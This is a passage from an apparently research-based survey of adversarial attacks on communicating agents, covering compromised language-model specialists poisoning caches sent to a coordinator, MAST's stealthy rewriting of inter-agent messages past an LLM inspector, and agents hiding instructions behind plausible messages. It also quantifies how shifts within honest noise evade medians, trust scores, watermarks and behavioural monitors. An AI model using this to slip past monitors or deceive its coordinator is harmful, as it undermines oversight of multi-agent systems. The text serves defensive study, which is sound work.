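Brito and Baquero ran the closest equivalent experiment with language-model agents. They used 65 questions and split the evidence for each among about four specialists. Every specialist sent a coordinator its cache and a short written statement, and the coordinator wrote the answer. Adding the caches raised the fraction of exactly correct answers from 0.231 with text alone to 0.338.

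They then compromised one specialist per question and altered its cache, starting with crude changes. Replacing part of the cache with random numbers, or multiplying it by eight, reduced accuracy to zero. A simple magnitude check stopped both attacks. It discarded at most one cache per question, and only if its values were more than 1.25 times as large as was typical of the other specialists' caches. The check caught the corrupted cache on all 65 questions and never discarded an honest one, and accuracy returned to normal. Reading the written statements was much less useful, because they still looked plausible.

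The check failed completely once the altered caches had a normal magnitude. The effect on the answers then depended on the direction of the change.

| Altered cache, at normal magnitude | Share of correct answers | Caches caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 0.323 | – |
| Random direction | 0.354 | 0 of 65 |
| Cache taken from another question | 0.338 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction chosen using the coordinator's model and the correct answer | 0.077 | 0 of 65 |

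The last attack left 5 of the original 21 correct answers. On 100 questions from a second dataset, the same method cut accuracy from 0.470 to 0.160, again with no detections.

When Brito and Baquero removed the compromised specialist's cache altogether, accuracy was 0.338, so nearly all of the drop came from what the attacker put in the cache, not from the loss of the specialist's evidence. The reinforcement-learning experiments mostly lacked this comparison.

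But this attacker had advantages that a real one may lack. It could calculate how each change would affect the coordinator's answer to that particular question, and it had to know the correct answer to steer the coordinator away from it. A change calculated for a neighbouring question lowered accuracy only to 0.246, a drop that could be due to chance with so few questions. A single change used for every question did no harm.

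### A learned filter and a signed message

As a possible improvement on a fixed limit on magnitude, Brito and Baquero trained a filter to recognize false caches and let it discard one suspicious cache per question. Against an attacker that ignored the filter, it raised accuracy from 0.123 to 0.169. When the attacker took the filter into account, accuracy was 0.092, compared with 0.108 when they discarded caches at random equally often. That difference is a single question, so the filter did no better or worse than chance. It discarded none of the 65 malicious caches.

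Flagging more messages can't easily fix this, because honest specialists can look unusual too. Even before the attacker adapted, the best simple statistic caught only 35% of malicious caches at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Message authentication, such as the keyed checksum described earlier, doesn't help either, because a compromised specialist can attach a valid checksum to a false cache. The attacker in the car experiments can also pass authentication because it has a valid identity.

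Beheshti and Xu try to narrow this gap with a watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the cache that depends on a secret key. As agents in a chain add to the cache, the earlier patterns remain, so a later check can look for all of them. When one agent discarded its input and made up a new cache, the check found the earlier agents' patterns in no more than 5 of 500 runs, which exposed the substitution. An agent that keeps its input and adds harmful content leaves those patterns in place, and they acknowledge that such agents "remain undetectable".

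The watermark may also be weaker against tampering in transit than the paper suggests. The check accepts any cache that scores above 0.01. Noise that reduced the agents' accuracy from 92.4% to zero lowered the average score only from 0.307 to 0.291. The paper counts these cases as detections because the pattern was still readable, but under its stated rule the receiver would have accepted the damaged caches.

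### Text that stays close in meaning

Most language-model agents still send each other text, which has no standard deviation, so *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, by Yan, Zhang and colleagues, uses similarity of meaning as the limit instead. Their system, MAST, intercepts messages between agents and rewrites them, subject to minimum scores on two measures of similarity to the original. In teams that wrote code, did research tasks or answered exam questions, it achieved its goal in 72% to 95% of cases. Another language model inspected the messages, and its verdicts gave MAST a stealth score of 67% to 83%. Removing the limit on meaning hardly changed the success rate but lowered the stealth score on one set of tasks from 79% to 54%. The attacker chose its own goal for each task, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be with a fixed goal. The paper also gives no false-alarm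 rate for the inspecting model, which makes it hard to judge how strict the inspection was. Similarity to the original is again a different limit from the honest spread, since changing one digit in a line of code can break the program while leaving the meaning score high. MAST works on the links between agents, so message authentication would stop it.

### Medians and trimmed means

Of these studies, only Tu and colleagues' used a median to pool messages, and none used a trimmed mean. The table compares the median with averaging in the same network, with one attacker.

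| Pooling | Four cars, no attack | Four cars, attacked | Six cars, no attack | Six cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.9 | 52.3 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| Median | 87.1 | 67.7 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

The median cut the loss from 38 points to 19 in groups of four, and from 17 to 4 in groups of six. It also preserved about four fifths of the benefit of going from two cars to six, but in the coverage task that Mitchell and colleagues studied, a median removed about four fifths of the benefit of communicating. This may be because cars looking at the same road have more similar observations than robots exploring different parts of a grid.

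This is encouraging for the median, but it may not carry over to messages within the honest spread. Suppose one of $n$ senders shifts its honest value by a small amount $\epsilon$, much less than the gaps between the senders' values. An average moves by $\epsilon/n$ in every coordinate. With an odd number of senders, the median moves by the full $\epsilon$ where the attacker's value is the middle one, which happens in about one coordinate in $n$, and doesn't move elsewhere. Over the whole message, the average movement is therefore the same:

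$$\frac{1}{n} \times \epsilon = \frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

A trimmed mean gives the same result, because the attacker's value remains after trimming in a fraction $(n-2f)/n$ of the coordinates and moves the mean by $\epsilon/(n-2f)$ in each. For very small shifts, the pooled message moves equally far under all three rules.

The median's better scores must then have another cause. Honest maps may agree almost exactly in many cells, such as those showing empty road. A change of 0.1 would exceed the honest spread there, and the median would limit it while an average would not. If so, the median's advantage would shrink against an attacker that stayed within the spread. The attack may also have been weaker against a median. It used gradients to adjust its changes only once per frame, and a median gives the attacker no gradient at coordinates where its value isn't in the middle. Tu and colleagues did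 not measure the honest spread, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

A median would probably also weaken the attack that moved cars by half a metre, at least if several honest cars can see the target. Enlarged values help the attacker because the fusion networks give them more weight, whereas a median is unaffected by how far beyond the middle a value lies. The version of the attack that uses normal-sized values would still need testing. In each cell, the attacker would have to outvote the honest cars that see the target where it really is. A median could also remove a hazard that only one honest car sees, as in the earlier example of the blocked road.

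The results for language-model agents cover detecting a false cache, not pooling caches. The specialists read different evidence, so positions in their caches don't correspond, and a coordinate-wise median would have little meaning.

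## Detecting a shift that looks like honest noise

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum use only the current step's messages. With only those messages, a receiver has little reason to reject one that an honest teammate could have sent. It gets more evidence by following each sender over many steps, testing all the numbers in a message together, or comparing messages with its own observations. An attacker can adapt to each of these checks, but doing so usually weakens the attack.

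### Averaging over time

Honest noise averages out over time, but a constant shift doesn't. Suppose an honest sender's value in one coordinate differs from the honest mean by independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $T$ steps, the average of these differences has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. A compromised sender that adds $z\sigma$ at every step has an average difference of $z\sigma$ however long the receiver watches. If the receiver raises an alarm at three standard deviations, the attacker reaches the threshold when

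$$z\sigma = \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \left(\frac{3}{z}\right)^2$$

The table applies this to shifts given by the formula in ALIE's 2019 preprint. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the noise at consecutive steps.

| Compromised senders | $z$ | Steps to detect, independent noise | Steps to detect, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5, or 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 144 | about 2,700 |
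| 2 of 5, or 4 of 10 | 0.84 | 13 | about 230 |
| 24 of 50 | 1.75 | 3 | about 44 |

If the attacker adds noise as large as the honest senders', its average exceeds the threshold only half the time at these points. Detecting the attacker 98% of the time takes about $(5/z)^2$ steps, or 400 steps when $z = 0.25$.

Correlated noise is likely in a team, because a robot behind a wall usually stays there for many steps. Honest senders can also have lasting biases. A robot with a slightly crooked camera that always shifts its reports by a quarter of a standard deviation looks exactly like an attacker with a $z$ of 0.25, and watching it for longer won't help tell the two apart.

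The formula also assumes that the receiver knows the honest mean, but in practice the receiver has to compare each sender with the others. With one attacker among five senders, this raises the number of steps needed from 144 to 180. Colluding attackers do more damage because they shift the baseline towards themselves, which makes honest senders look biased in the opposite direction. If two of five senders shift their messages by 0.84 standard deviations, they cross the threshold after about 29 steps, but the three honest senders cross it too, after about 64.

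Many attacks would be over before the alarm went off. Mitchell and colleagues scored their coverage task after 58 steps, and the attack that shifted the apparent position of cars needed only three frames. An attacker can also avoid the alarm by shifting only some of its messages. Over 144 steps, an alarm set at three standard deviations allows a total shift of just under 36 times the standard deviation of a single message, so the attacker could shift any 35 messages by one standard deviation each and keep the rest honest. A second alarm with a shorter window of nine steps would at least catch a shift of that size if it lasted nine steps in a row.

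### Why the receiver has to remember who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem on the permanent error of memoryless rules shows the benefit of keeping a record of senders. Their proof compares two training problems with a single parameter $x$. In the first, every worker is honest. A worker's gradient is usually $hx$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves, but with a small probability $p$ it is $hx - \sigma/\sqrt{p}$. The average gradient is therefore $hx - \sigma\sqrt{p}$, and the best value of $x$ is $\sigma\sqrt{p}/h$.

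In the second problem, every honest gradient is $hx$ and the best value of $x$ is 0. As in the single-step argument, compromised workers imitate the rare gradients of the first problem, so the server receives the same collection of gradients in both problems in every round. If the server ignores who sent them, it must update $x$ identically in both, so it can't find the best value of $x$ in both.

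Let $\delta$ be the compromised share of workers. With $p = \delta/6$, the attacker has at least an even chance of controlling enough workers in every round, and the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{h}$$

A server that keeps records can distinguish the two problems, because the rare gradients come from different workers over time in the first problem and from the same few workers in the second.

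The theorem requires $\delta n \geq 4(1 + \ln T)$, or at least 23 compromised workers for 100 rounds. It doesn't formally cover a team of ten, although the same reasoning suggests why memory should help there. The remedy also depends on the attacker controlling the same senders throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the compromised set can change every round, their lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. An attacker that can tamper with any radio link can change the set in this way, which is one reason to authenticate messages.

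### Momentum and running totals

To use the past, Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send its momentum instead of its latest gradient:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i$$

With independent noise, this multiplies the honest standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which is 0.23 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.07 for $\beta = 0.99$. A steady shift keeps its full size, so a shift of 0.3 original standard deviations equals 1.3 of the new ones for $\beta = 0.9$ and 4.2 for $\beta = 0.99$. The attacker can stay hidden by shrinking its shift to match the new spread, but it then moves the pooled value only about a quarter as far for $\beta = 0.9$ and a fourteenth as far for $\beta = 0.99$.

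They tested momentum on CIFAR10 with 25 workers, five of them running ALIE. Without momentum, every robust aggregator they tried lost a lot of accuracy. Adding it generally improved all of them. Their own aggregator, centered clipping, did best and came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. They show these results only as curves, so the exact gains are unclear.

Centered clipping starts from the previous round's pooled vector $v$, limits how far each message can pull away from it, and averages the results:

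$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. The proof covers at most 10% compromised workers and has a very large constant, 4,000, in its error bound. The case for using it against five attackers among 25 therefore rests on the experiments.

Attackers can use history too. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) observe that centered clipping reacts only to a message's distance from the previous pooled vector, which the server broadcasts. Their attack moves the false messages closer to that vector, so clipping barely affects them, and adds a perturbation at right angles. It reduced accuracy by up to 33% in image-classification tests and worked against the trimmed mean as well. The attacker in these tests could reconstruct every honest gradient but did not need to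 know which aggregator the server used. A robot that broadcasts its pooled estimate to the team would give an attacker the same kind of reference point.

Another drawback of momentum in a team is that a running average lags behind events. With $\beta = 0.9$, the lag is nine steps. If robots report ten times a second on a target moving at one metre per second, their averaged reports trail it by 0.9 metres, four times the honest spread in the first robot example. A receiver can avoid this lag by pooling current messages as usual and keeping a running average only of each sender's difference from the others.

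*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes a similar method, SafeguardSGD. The server keeps running totals of each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. It finds a worker whose total is close to those of more than half the workers, and permanently removes any worker whose total is too far from that worker's. The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window's length, as accumulated honest noise does, while the total of a steady shift grows in proportion to the length. The paper proves that a compromised worker that stays within the limits can't slow training much, and presents the method as the first to withstand both ALIE and inner-product manipulation.

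Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent removal is risky and that resetting the list of suspects at the end of each window makes the method sensitive to the window's length. Permanent removal would be especially harmful in a small team, where a robot with a crooked camera may be the only one that can see part of the scene.

### Testing many numbers together

Testing each coordinate separately is slow and produces many false alarms. If five honest senders each send 64 numbers, a threshold of three standard deviations on every number gives an average of 0.9 false alarms per check. When a shift affects all 64 numbers, the receiver can combine them by averaging each number's difference from the honest mean over time, then adding up the squares of those averages for each sender. Assuming independent noise and a known honest mean, this detects a fixed shift of 0.25 standard deviations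 in every number in about ten steps, compared with 144 for separate tests.

An attacker can avoid this by changing direction at every step. However, a receiver knows its own policy, so it can measure how far each message pushes its decision away from the action that the other messages favour. In the earlier example with 64 equal weights, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations with every sign matched to the weights pushes the decision by

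$$0.25 \times \sqrt{64} = 2$$

times as much as an honest message's noise typically does. Averaging this push over three steps is enough for a three-sigma alarm, even if the harmful direction changes each time. The alignment that makes a long message dangerous also makes it visible to a receiver that knows where to look. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep its total push on the decision within what honest noise produces.

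As before, the calculation fails if honest errors affect all 64 numbers together. The check would also flag the honest robot that sees around a corner and keeps warning teammates about something they can't see.

Federated learning has related methods that don't require knowing the harmful direction. Divide-and-conquer (DnC), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed together with Min-Max and Min-Sum, is a spectral filter. It samples some coordinates, subtracts the average message, and finds the direction along which the messages differ most. It then discards the senders furthest out in that direction. This relies on honest noise scattering in many directions while colluding senders all shift the same way.

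A very small shift can still hide from this test. For long vectors with independent, equal noise, the line between $f$ identical false vectors and the honest average shows more variation than a typical direction of honest noise only if

$$\frac{f(n-f)}{n}z^2 + \frac{f}{n} > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad z > \frac{1}{\sqrt{f}}$$

The first term comes from the shift and the second from noise in the honest average. With ten compromised workers, the threshold is 0.32, just above the 0.3 that Xu and colleagues used in their tests of ALIE.

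Xu and colleagues' SignGuard filter counts the positive, negative and zero entries in each vector. If every coordinate were like the earlier example, where the attack turned a mean of 0.1 into −0.05, about 63% of an honest worker's entries would be positive but none of the attacker's would be, even though each of the attacker's entries would look normal by itself. SignGuard groups the workers by these proportions and keeps the largest group. It also discards vectors of abnormal length.

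The table shows the best accuracy each filter reached with 10 of 50 workers compromised. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and AG-News contains news articles to sort by topic.

| Dataset | No attack, averaging | DnC, ALIE | DnC, Min-Max | SignGuard, ALIE | SignGuard, Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.5% | 71.8% | 88.4% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
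| CIFAR10 | 93.2% | 47.4% | 52.9% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| AG-News | 89.4% | 76.6% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 89.2% |

DnC did better against Min-Max than against ALIE on three of the four datasets. This fits the calculation, since Min-Max normally allows a larger shift, but the calculation doesn't explain DnC's poor result against Min-Max on CIFAR10. Xu and colleagues describe DnC as unstable during training.

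On CIFAR10, SignGuard kept 95% of the honest gradients under ALIE and none of the malicious ones. But an attacker can choose a shift that doesn't change the proportions of positive and negative entries. When compromised workers reversed their gradients, which had roughly equal numbers of each, SignGuard kept 39% of the malicious gradients and only 69% of the honest ones. A variant that also compared the gradients' directions kept 10% of the malicious ones.

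With only five teammates, both filters have few messages to compare, even if the messages are long. DnC can't find a shared direction when there is only one attacker, and by the formula above it would detect that attacker only at a $z$ above 1. With two attackers among five and a $z$ of 0.84, the variation along the attackers' direction is 1.25 times that of a typical noise direction. If messages have 64 numbers, the larger of the honest noise directions reaches about 1.16 times the typical variation by chance, so the receiver can't reliably tell it from the attackers' direction.

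Sign counts are also noisy in short messages. Among 64 numbers centred on zero, the share of positive ones varies by about six percentage points between honest senders. A uniform downward shift of 0.3 standard deviations, with as much noise added as honest messages have, lowers the share by 12 points, less than twice the normal variation. If the attacker matches the signs of its shift to those of the policy's weights, and equal numbers of those weights are positive and negative, the share doesn't change. The count is also useless for networks whose messages contain no negative numbers.

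### Messages that are too alike

ALIE's identical messages can expose the attacker. Two honest robots with separate cameras almost never report identical lists of unrounded numbers, so exact copies are strong evidence of collusion. Xu and colleagues note that when all the attackers send the same vector, even a simple method that sorts senders into two groups can separate them from the honest senders.

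The attacker can fix this by adding separate noise to each copy. If the added noise has a variance of $(1 - z^2)\sigma^2$, a false message lies as far from the honest ones, on average, as they lie from one another. The noise weakens the attack most against Krum. When messages are long, Krum almost always selects a noise-free message near the honest mean, but it selects a single attacker's noisy message only about as often as any honest sender's.

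Close similarity between messages stops being a clue when messages are rounded or consist of a few symbols, because honest teammates then often send the same thing. Similarity also can't reveal a single compromised teammate unless that teammate copies an honest message.

### The receiver's own view and trust scores

A receiver can also check messages against its own observations. If a robot sees the target about as well as its teammates do, comparing a sender's reports with the robot's own readings takes twice as many steps as comparing them with a known honest mean, or 288 steps for a $z$ of 0.25. Unlike a comparison with the other senders, this check works even if most of them collude. A robot that can't see the target yet can check old reports once it reaches the target, as long as it remembers who sent them.

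Trust scores turn such comparisons into a weight for each sender. Ghosh, Dey and Marchetti (2026), in *Degeneracy-Aware Resilient Resource Allocation in Cell-Free Cache-Aided MU-MIMO Networks*, combine them with a trimmed mean in a simulated wireless network. Each agent compares what a neighbour broadcasts with its own estimate and votes for the neighbour if the two agree within three standard deviations. The votes of more trusted agents count for more. The neighbour's trust $\tau_j$ then moves part of the way towards its share of favourable votes $\mu_j$:

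$$\tau_j \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\tau_j + \eta\,\mu_j$$

with $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.3. When agents pool messages, they drop the highest and lowest values and weight the rest by trust.

Ghosh and colleagues write that trimming catches large deviations and trust catches small, persistent ones, but the voting rule makes the second claim doubtful. If differences between honest agents follow a normal distribution, an honest sender passes 99.7% of the votes. An attacker with the same noise plus a shift of 0.25 standard deviations passes 99.6%, falling to 98.5% with a shift of 0.84 and 89% with a shift of 1.75. The attacker's trust settles near these values, which hardly reduces its weight.

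The proof that trust in an attacker falls to zero assumes that attackers who survive the trimming fail the vote, but a message within the honest spread can pass it. The method is flawed because each vote discards the size and direction of the disagreement. Averaging the disagreement before applying the threshold would recover the $(3/z)^2$ rule.

In the simulations, throughput held up until about 19% of users were compromised. Those users spread corrupted content and reported arbitrary messages, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform under a small shift. The method also assumes that most of each honest agent's neighbours are honest. For a sparsely connected network, the predicted limit falls to 4.5% of users.

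### Watching how teammates behave

Another approach is to look for strange behaviour instead of strange messages. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested this in simulated grids of traffic lights, where each agent controls one junction and learns which neighbours to listen to. The detector records which situations each agent encounters, what it does in them and how it moves from one situation to the next. It also records how likely the agent is to use each communication link, then looks for agents that differ from the rest.

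Some compromised traffic lights always showed the same phase, and others coordinated on one phase. The remaining attacks inverted an agent's queue readings or added random noise to them. The table gives the average AUC, which is the chance that a compromised agent gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Guessing would give 0.5. The "combined" method uses both behaviour and communication links, and the "readings only" method is based on statistically unusual observations.

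| Attack | 25 agents, combined | 25 agents, readings only | 100 agents, combined | 100 agents, readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Coordinated actions | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Inverted readings | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Random noise | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The detector worked well only in the larger grid and against agents that acted strangely. Its best AUC there was 0.98, with 10% of the agents compromised. Even then, roughly a quarter of the agents it flagged were honest, although it had been given the true number of attackers. In the smaller grid, a simple check of message consistency had a slightly higher average AUC than the detector over the three attacks to which the check applied.

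Murimi did not test messages that stay within the honest distribution. An attacker that changes only its messages would leave the behavioural record almost unchanged. Of the attacks tested, random noise looks most like ordinary variation, and the combined detector did barely better than guessing against it. Cutting the links to flagged agents did not reliably help, and it significantly harmed traffic under one of the random-noise attacks.

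*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes monitoring teams of language models by comparing each agent's internal activations with their average during normal runs. This might reveal an agent that follows hidden instructions while writing plausible messages. The method requires trustworthy access to the activations, which an attacker that controls the agent's computer could falsify.

### Attacks that match the expected statistics

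Every detector so far looks for some difference between normal and attacked data. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, ask how much harm an attacker can do while limiting that difference as a whole. Their attacker controls everything the victim observes. It minimises the victim's reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P - \log Q] \leq \epsilon$$

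where $P$ is the probability of each sequence of observations and actions without an attack, and $Q$ is its probability under attack. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, limits how well any test can separate the two. If it is zero, even the best possible detector can only guess. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack that achieves this a perfect illusory attack.

For normally distributed noise, shifting one number by $z$ standard deviations gives a divergence of $z^2/2$ per step. Over $(3/z)^2$ steps the total is 4.5 for any $z$, so the time-averaging rule is a special case of this limit. An attacker staying below 4.5 across 64 numbers and 100 steps can shift each number by only 0.0375 standard deviations. If the receiver averages five messages and uses the weights from the earlier example, this changes the score gap by at most 0.05, far too little to overcome a margin of 1.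 An attacker that attacks at only one step can shift each number ten times as far and change the gap by 0.48. Real detectors know less about the honest distribution than this calculation assumes, so a real attacker could make larger shifts without being detected.

A one-step example in the paper shows what an attacker gives up to be perfectly stealthy. The world is in state A one third of the time and in state B otherwise, and the victim must choose an action that suits the state. Without an attack, the victim earns 1 point on average. An attacker that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then receives reports of A two thirds of the time and could notice the attack after about 18 rounds.

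To match the honest message frequencies, the attacker reports B whenever the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The victim still sees A one third of the time and now earns 1/6 of a point. Complete stealth therefore reduces the damage by one sixth. The reduction is small partly because the reported returns imply that the right choice is worth more in the rarer state, where the attacker can lie every time.

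For longer tasks, the attacker can invent a false starting point and then simulate how the world would respond to the victim's actions. The victim sees consistent motion that does not come from the system it is controlling. On four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested perfect attacks of this kind and learned ones that permit a small divergence. The detector added up anomaly scores over time and falsely flagged 3% of normal runs.

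The detector caught existing attacks almost every time but rarely caught the learned illusory attacks. Without detection, the existing attacks did more damage. If detected attacks are assumed to do no damage, the learned illusory attacks did the most on average. Ten human participants also had trouble telling the illusory attacks from normal runs, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

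A compromised teammate has much less control than this attacker, because the receiver has its own observation and also receives messages from honest teammates. To stay perfectly hidden, the false messages would have to keep their normal relationship to both. The compromised teammate could then do a great deal of harm if it sees something nobody else can, but little if its messages are redundant.

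Suppose only the compromised robot can see around the corner, and something blocks the road 10% of the time. The robot reports a clear road whenever the road is blocked, and a blocked road one ninth of the time when the road is clear. It still reports a blocked road 10% of the time, but every warning is false and the team is never warned of a real obstacle. No check on the messages alone can detect this. The receiver can detect it by comparing reports with what it later encounters, but it may first discover a false report by hitting an obstacle.

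### Narrowing the honest spread

A designer can also make honest messages more alike, so that an attacker has to stay closer to them to blend in. In *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) have workers send gradients corrected to contain less noise during training, and the server combines them with a geometric median. In their tests, this method was more robust to several attacks than ordinary training with robust aggregation.

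A shared reference frame may be the easiest way for a team of robots to reduce the spread of honest reports. If robots report a target's position relative to themselves, honest reports differ by as much as the robots' own positions do. Converting the reports to metres from a common marker removes those differences without losing information, provided each robot has an accurate estimate of its own position. If the errors in those estimates differ between robots, they add to the honest spread.

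Less noisy encoders help in the same way. Averaging four independent camera frames halves the noise, so the four honest robots in the first example might report 9.85, 9.95, 10.05 and 10.15 metres east instead of 9.7 to 10.3. An attacker that copies the highest report then shifts Krum's output by only 0.15 metres instead of 0.3, and the robot driving around an obstacle still passes it on the correct side.

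Rounding messages can remove a small adversarial shift, but it also removes small differences between honest messages. A designer could choose rounding steps small enough to preserve the differences that affect the receiver's action, although those differences may be hard to identify in a learned message.

Penalising agents during training for sending messages unlike their teammates' risks removing disagreement that carries information. The robot that sees the blocked road may learn to report something closer to 0.05 than to 0.90. The team would then lose its warning, which would shrink the honest spread and make the attack easier to detect.

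It is safer for agents to report what they can see as well as what they conclude. In the example with one honest robot and one compromised robot at the corner, the three robots that can't see around it would abstain instead of reporting a low probability. The receiver would then have one report of 0.90 and one of 0.05. It couldn't determine which was false, but it could detect that the only two robots that could see around the corner disagreed, and slow down.
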